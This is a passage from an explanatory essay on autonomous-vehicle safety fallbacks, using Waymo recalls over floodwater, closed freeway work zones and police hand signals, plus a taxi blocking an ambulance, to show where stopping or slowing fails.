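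A collision monitor classifies a taxi stopped in front of an ambulance as safe, because the taxi is touching nothing and can stay there indefinitely. The usual backup set for a car includes this state for the same reason. A better backup set would exclude places that emergency vehicles need, but the taxi would then have to recognise those places and be able to move out of them.

### Recalls for not stopping

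In other incidents, vehicles failed to stop when they should have. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The water swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) says that on faster roads the vehicles might detect standing water and slow down without stopping.

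Slowing down makes most hazards less dangerous, but a flood can carry away a slow car too. Stopping would have worked only before the taxi reached the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, tightened weather restrictions and changed the vehicles' maps. These measures keep vehicles away from places where the fallback may not work.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway work zones. Motor1 reports that the company had already restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls in November, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One again concerned closed freeway lanes. Days earlier, California's DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited three entries into construction zones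 and an attempt to pass a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

The other November recall concerned vehicles that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The difficult decision was when to move again, which is the same problem as deciding when a switch should return control after an override. A car can normally proceed when a junction is empty, but not while an officer is holding traffic back. The system has to latch the stop until the officer waves the car on or leaves. If the car can't read the signal, a person has to release it, which again means a queue for human help.
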